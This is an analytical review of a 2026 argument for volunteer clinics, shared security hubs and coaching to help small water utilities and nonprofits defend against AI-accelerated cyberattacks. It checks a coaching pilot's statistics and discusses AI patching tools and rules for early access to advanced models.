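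The Bluetooth flaw is easier to contain than one that attackers can reach over the internet. Jorge Pena Queralta, a robotics expert interviewed by the Swiss university ZHAW, described the danger as coming from a hacker in the same room, and explained why he considered the university's own humanoid still secure. But an intruder who takes over a robot could use it to attack other systems. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI agent on the G1, and it mapped possible attacks on the manufacturer's online services. They did not carry out these attacks.

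A hijacked robot could also injure people. *AI is interacting with the real world*, an April 2026 World Economic Forum article, deals with this danger. The Forum lists it under Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, not under Cleaveland. The article describes cars that slow down when they should accelerate and warehouse robots that put the wrong medicine in a container. It recommends physical limits and mechanical overrides that work regardless of the AI's decisions.

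The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* advises owners to connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn off Bluetooth. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which few small organisations could do. He and Andreas Makris hold Unitree responsible for making its robots secure in the long term and want the company to respond better to users and researchers who report problems.

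## The field experience behind her case for human help, and her position on regulation

In the second half of *Project Kaleidoscope*, Cleaveland argues that free tools, software and "tokens" (credits for using AI models) will not be enough on their own, because the problem is "more about humans than it is about technology". A food bank that gets a free AI defence agent still needs someone to set it up, read its warnings and act on them.

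Her colleague Sarah Powazek, who runs CLTC's work on public interest cybersecurity, described a survey of San Francisco nonprofits that shows how rare such a person is, in the Institute for Security and Technology's podcast *Bridging the Cybersecurity Resource Gap* (2025). The survey found that 53% had no full-time IT worker. The rest had one for every 96 employees, compared with a usual ratio of about one to 34. About 85% knew of at least one attack on them, most often phishing, followed by fraudulent business emails and bank or card fraud. These attacks work by deceiving people, which supports Cleaveland's point about humans but suggests that AI-written exploits are not yet the main danger to such organisations.

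### The four parts of the plan at one water utility

The East Rio Hondo Water Supply Corporation serves about 9,300 customers in rural southern Texas. The person responsible for its security had no previous security training, according to Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. It is the kind of utility Cleaveland has in mind, though she does not mention it, and it shows what each part of her plan would add.

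First, she wants more volunteers, recruited through university clinics, state civilian cyber corps and company programs. A volunteer at East Rio Hondo could list the computers that control the pumps, check which ones outsiders can reach over the internet, and help write a plan for running the system by hand. *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, describes a two-year effort that recruited nearly 450 volunteer experts for utilities in seven states. But the utility will still need someone to watch its network after the volunteers leave.

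The second part, the shared service hubs, is meant to do this. A hub could be a regional security operations centre, whose staff monitor many organisations at once, or a company that sells the same service below the market price. Cleaveland names Texas among the states that already have regional centres. She also suggests that hubs use "circuit riders", experts who travel from one rural utility to the next. The US Department of Agriculture has long paid for circuit riders to help with other water problems, and in 2025 it completed a year-long trial of adding cybersecurity to their work. FDD reports that the trial produced 24 full assessments and nearly 300 direct contacts, and that utilities were most willing to take part when someone came in person and used plain language.

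The third part links these services, so that a volunteer who finds an outdated pump controller knows which hub can monitor it, and the hub knows whom to call in an emergency. Links also affect whether a utility accepts help. The organisers of the programme that East Rio Hondo joined phoned more than 1,100 utilities, and only a handful started. Microsoft found that more than half of the utilities recruited through trade associations finished, compared with a third of those recruited in other ways.

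East Rio Hondo has already gained some of the fourth part, security knowledge inside the organisation. With a coach's help, its security lead trained the other employees, who became better at recognising phishing emails. They told the lead that they had not realised how exposed they were. The organisation keeps this knowledge after the coach leaves, at least for as long as the trained employees stay.

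On 31 August 2026 the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a larger, six-month trial in Texas that will connect local water utilities with free services from federal agencies, the state and private companies. The project resembles the second and third parts of Cleaveland's plan, though there is no sign that she influenced it.

### The study of coached utilities

Cleaveland cites one figure in support of human help, that a water utility with a coach was three times more likely to complete a security programme than one working alone. The figure comes from a pilot run by FDD and the Cyber Readiness Institute (CRI), which offers free security training to small organisations. Microsoft sponsored the pilot and published the results in March 2026.

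Each utility appointed a "Cyber Leader", who took a free course on passwords, software updates, phishing and the safe storage of files. To finish, the Cyber Leader also had to submit written policies and a plan for responding to attacks, and confirm that employees had received training. Coaches met regularly with the Cyber Leaders to help them. The organisers hoped to recruit up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities. They got 113 expressions of interest; 72 utilities began and 43 finished. Roughly a third of the participants were large.

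Of the 72 utilities, 60 had a coach and 12 chose to go without one. Microsoft reports that 76.7% of the coached utilities and 23.3% of the others completed the programme. The "three times" claim comes from the ratio of these percentages, but the percentages are inconsistent with the other numbers.

| | With a coach | Without a coach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began the programme | 60 | 12 | 72 |
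| Finished, if the percentages are completion rates | 46 | 3 | 49 |
| Finished, if the percentages are shares of all finishers | 33 | 10 | 43 |

Only the last row gives the 43 finishers that Microsoft reports. The two percentages also add up to exactly 100, as shares of a single group would. Most likely, someone mistook the share of finishers who had a coach for the share of coached utilities that finished. If so, 55% of the coached utilities finished and 83% of the uncoached ones did, the reverse of what Cleaveland thought she was citing. This is an inference, because Microsoft does not give the number of finishers in each group, but the published counts cannot support her figure.

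Cleaveland and others repeated the result as its publishers had presented it. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported the same two rates. In the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Beyond the Tap*, the institute's managing director said the completion rate with a coach was "over 300% higher". That would be wrong even if the two rates were right, because a rate 3.3 times as high is 230% higher.

This doesn't show that coaching puts utilities off. The group had only twelve members, and they selected themselves. A utility with a capable IT department, for example, might well turn down a coach and finish easily. To measure the effect of coaching, the organisers would have had to assign coaches at random.

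The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* offers somewhat better evidence, comparing three of the institute's other pilots. In the pilot with coaches, 72% of participants finished, compared with 11% and 41% in the two without. The participants may have differed in other ways, but the gap is at least consistent with Cleaveland's argument. One water utility's Cyber Leader also said that she finished only because she felt accountable to her coach. On the other hand, several participants stopped 84% of the way through the course, apparently because a lesson headed "Congratulations" made them think they were done. The institute could fix that by moving the lesson.

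Completing a programme also does not show that a utility will suffer fewer attacks. A utility that finishes has policies, a response plan and some trained employees, which ought to help, but the pilot did not compare later attacks on coached and uncoached utilities. None of the 57 utilities that answered the survey reported a ransomware attack during the pilot, but without a comparison group this is weak evidence that the coaching helped. More than 90% of them said they understood the basics better, and a similar share expected to act on what they had learned.

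The same survey supports Cleaveland's diagnosis more directly. When Microsoft asked why utilities might not follow the recommendations, 26 respondents mentioned a lack of security staff, 24 a lack of money and 13 a lack of guidance. Some utilities had only one employee. Free software would not solve their problem, and neither would a coach who added work without giving them time to do it.

### How a cybersecurity clinic works

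Universities modelled cybersecurity clinics on those in law and medical schools. A clinic typically has 15 to 40 students a term and one or two staff to guide them, according to New America's *Cybersecurity Clinics Create Online Defense for the Public Good* (2022). Students assess a client's risks, draft its security policies, write a plan for responding to attacks and train its employees, but they do not usually run its network.

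The work varies with the client. Powazek described Indiana University students who sat in a fire engine with local firefighters and discussed what digital equipment the firefighters had and how an attack on it could stop them fighting fires. Powazek also mentioned students at the Rochester Institute of Technology who test a small business's defences by trying to break in. Berkeley's clinic helps nonprofits that face political attacks and teaches them to use encrypted messaging and leave fewer traces online.

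By July 2026 the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics had 60 clinics in eight countries, including 44 in 29 US states. Dakota State University's *DSU celebrates five years of the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics* (2026) reports five-year totals of more than 3,700 students and 900 community organisations. Claremont Graduate University's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026) reports 2,238 students and 713 organisations for 2025 alone. Either the clinics did most of their work in that one year, or the two sources count different things. Neither set of figures measures how well the organisations withstood attacks afterwards.

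Much of the growth has depended on Google. Its charitable arm, Google.org, gave ten colleges and universities $500,000 each, as Google announced in *10 schools building cybersecurity skills with Google.org funding*. It then promised $1 million each to 15 new clinics, according to Google's *New investments to help build the U.S. cybersecurity workforce*. That makes 25 grants, and the US now has 44 clinics. The Consortium wants a clinic in every state by 2030, according to the Strauss Center's *Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics Welcomes 15 New Clinics*.

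Cleaveland has an interest in her first recommendation because she chairs the network it would expand. Her biography beside the article discloses this role, but the article does not mention Google's money. She also knows the field from her years with the clinics. Google sells AI security tools, and she argues that tools are not enough, so her advice is not simply what the company would want to hear. Still, a reader deciding whether to fund more clinics would want evidence from someone outside the network.

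### Her earlier statements on clinics

Cleaveland made much the same case before frontier models became part of it. In July 2022 she told New America that the clinics' clients lacked the resources to defend themselves, and that she wanted to expand the clinic model in the United States and abroad. In an undated statement to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), she described clinics as "filling an essential gap" in their communities. Romans quoted her in *CISA Publishes Guide to Support University Cybersecurity Clinics* when she was co-chair of the Consortium, which then had just over a dozen American clinics.

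The threats Cleaveland talks about have changed. In 2022 she listed surveillance, online harassment and disinformation alongside cyberattacks, which were relevant to a Berkeley clinic whose clients included reproductive rights, LGBTQ and indigenous groups. By 2026 her examples were schools, dentists and water utilities, and she warned that AI would find flaws faster than people could patch them. She already had the idea of human help, but AI gave her a reason for urgency and for hubs that keep working after the students' term ends.

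Her list of partners changed too. In the earlier statement she thanked CISA, which was promising the clinics a resource guide, more contact with its regional advisers and help finding grants. Her 2026 article takes most of its examples from state programmes, universities and nonprofits, and does not name CISA. She gives no reason for the omission. In the meantime, CISA had cut its funding for some associations that provide hands-on help, a decision Microsoft criticised in its report on the coaching pilot.

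### Too few people, better tools or safer products

There may be too few volunteers. The Indiana clinic takes about 20 clients a year and has a waiting list, according to ABC57's *How IU’s Cybersecurity Clinic is addressing ‘cyber hygiene’ while training students*. The United States has about 156,000 public water systems, and more than 97% of them serve fewer than 10,000 customers. Even if all the clinics worked only for these small systems, they would need over 200 years at their 2025 pace to visit each one once.

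Clinics may also be too slow, since AI agents can write an exploit within hours and students work to a university timetable. But clinics are mostly useful before an attack. A utility that has added a second login check and practised running its pumps by hand is better off however fast the attacker is. Cleaveland's hubs could do the continuous monitoring, and one hub can serve hundreds of organisations. Her plan therefore depends more on the hubs than on the volunteers, but she does not estimate how many hubs the country needs or what they would cost.

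A more serious challenge to her argument is that AI may soon do the patching. At a panel in Washington a week after her article, Kate Charlet of Google described the company's CodeMender tool, which finds flaws and writes fixes for them. *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026), the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's transcript of the panel, also records why other panellists thought people would remain the bottleneck. Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast, like the National Academies' experts, stressed the work of installing patches safely. Ari Schwartz, who heads the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, described an infrastructure company that could handle three patches in an update but suddenly received 50. Its supplier warned it to expect as many each week from every piece of software it ran.

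Schwartz had also heard from companies that defence takes more human work than finding flaws and costs more in AI use. But he thought ordinary unpatched flaws could eventually disappear, and Charlet expected the hard period to last 12 to 18 months. If they are right, the need for help with patching is urgent but may be temporary, while other needs would last longer. Schwartz said security specialists still considered stolen or misused identities the main way attackers get in, and he expected AI to make fraud worse. A small utility will also need someone with the authority to decide whether to shut down a pump controller, even if an AI agent recommends doing so.

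Others would put more of the burden on the companies that make the products. If suppliers shipped software with fewer flaws and safer default settings, a village utility would have less to patch and need fewer volunteers. Cleaveland does not discuss this option in her article. Safer products would be the better answer to attacks like the one on Canvas. But utilities would still need some human help, because they may keep old control equipment for many years and a safer product does not stop an employee from paying a false invoice.

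There is a related argument for holding AI companies to higher standards. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney and Python (2026) blame recent break-ins by AI systems on companies that neglected basic precautions during testing. Volunteers at a food bank could do nothing about that negligence, but Cleaveland's article is about deliberate attacks.

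### Regulation and early access to models

Cleaveland states her position on AI regulation in one clause, writing that government, universities, industry and civil society can act "regardless of whether or how soon federal AI regulation arrives". She neither supports nor opposes any particular rule there. She does not want to wait for regulation and she takes the dangers seriously, but neither fact shows whether she favours regulation.

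At the time, federal AI policy relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June, three days before her article, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages but does not require developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Two days later, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a new House proposal. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, none of which had reached the House floor.

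Her clause also leaves open what she thinks of security rules that are not about AI. Congress is considering a Water Cyber Shield Act, which would have the Environmental Protection Agency set security standards for water systems and require utilities to fix serious weaknesses. FDD notes that the industry would rather write its own standards. Either approach could create more demand for the help Cleaveland proposes, because a utility with one employee cannot meet a standard alone.

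The executive order is also meant to help small organisations. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House promises to make AI security tools and services easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. By Cleaveland's reasoning, the tools and services will do little good unless someone helps the recipients use them.

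She does see a place for the most advanced models as long as shared hubs handle them, and she suggests that the hubs "could partner with the frontier AI labs for early access to defensive models". A small utility could then benefit from a model like Mythos without running it. But the AI company would still choose its partners, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing, and Cleaveland does not say how a hub in Oregon would get chosen.

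In "Responsible Advanced Access", published by Aspen Digital, Chernow and three Comcast colleagues propose a way to address this gap. They argue that no single company knows enough about every kind of infrastructure to decide alone who gets a model first, and that secret choices could give some businesses an unfair advantage. They want a public framework that establishes who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and who sets the rules and the penalties for misuse. They base it on the established practice for reporting software flaws, in which researchers tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix. They do not think this requires licensing or heavy regulation.

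Comcast would be a strong candidate under such a framework, which would favour organisations whose failure could threaten national security, the economy or public safety. East Rio Hondo probably would not qualify. A hub that protects hundreds of utilities might qualify if it met the requirements for keeping the model secure, so the two proposals could work together.

Early access may matter less to small organisations than either proposal implies. Charlet told the Washington panel that defenders can make real progress without the latest models, and reminded the audience of passwords and second login checks. For a utility that has not yet dealt with those, a coach or circuit rider would probably help more than a place on Anthropic's list.
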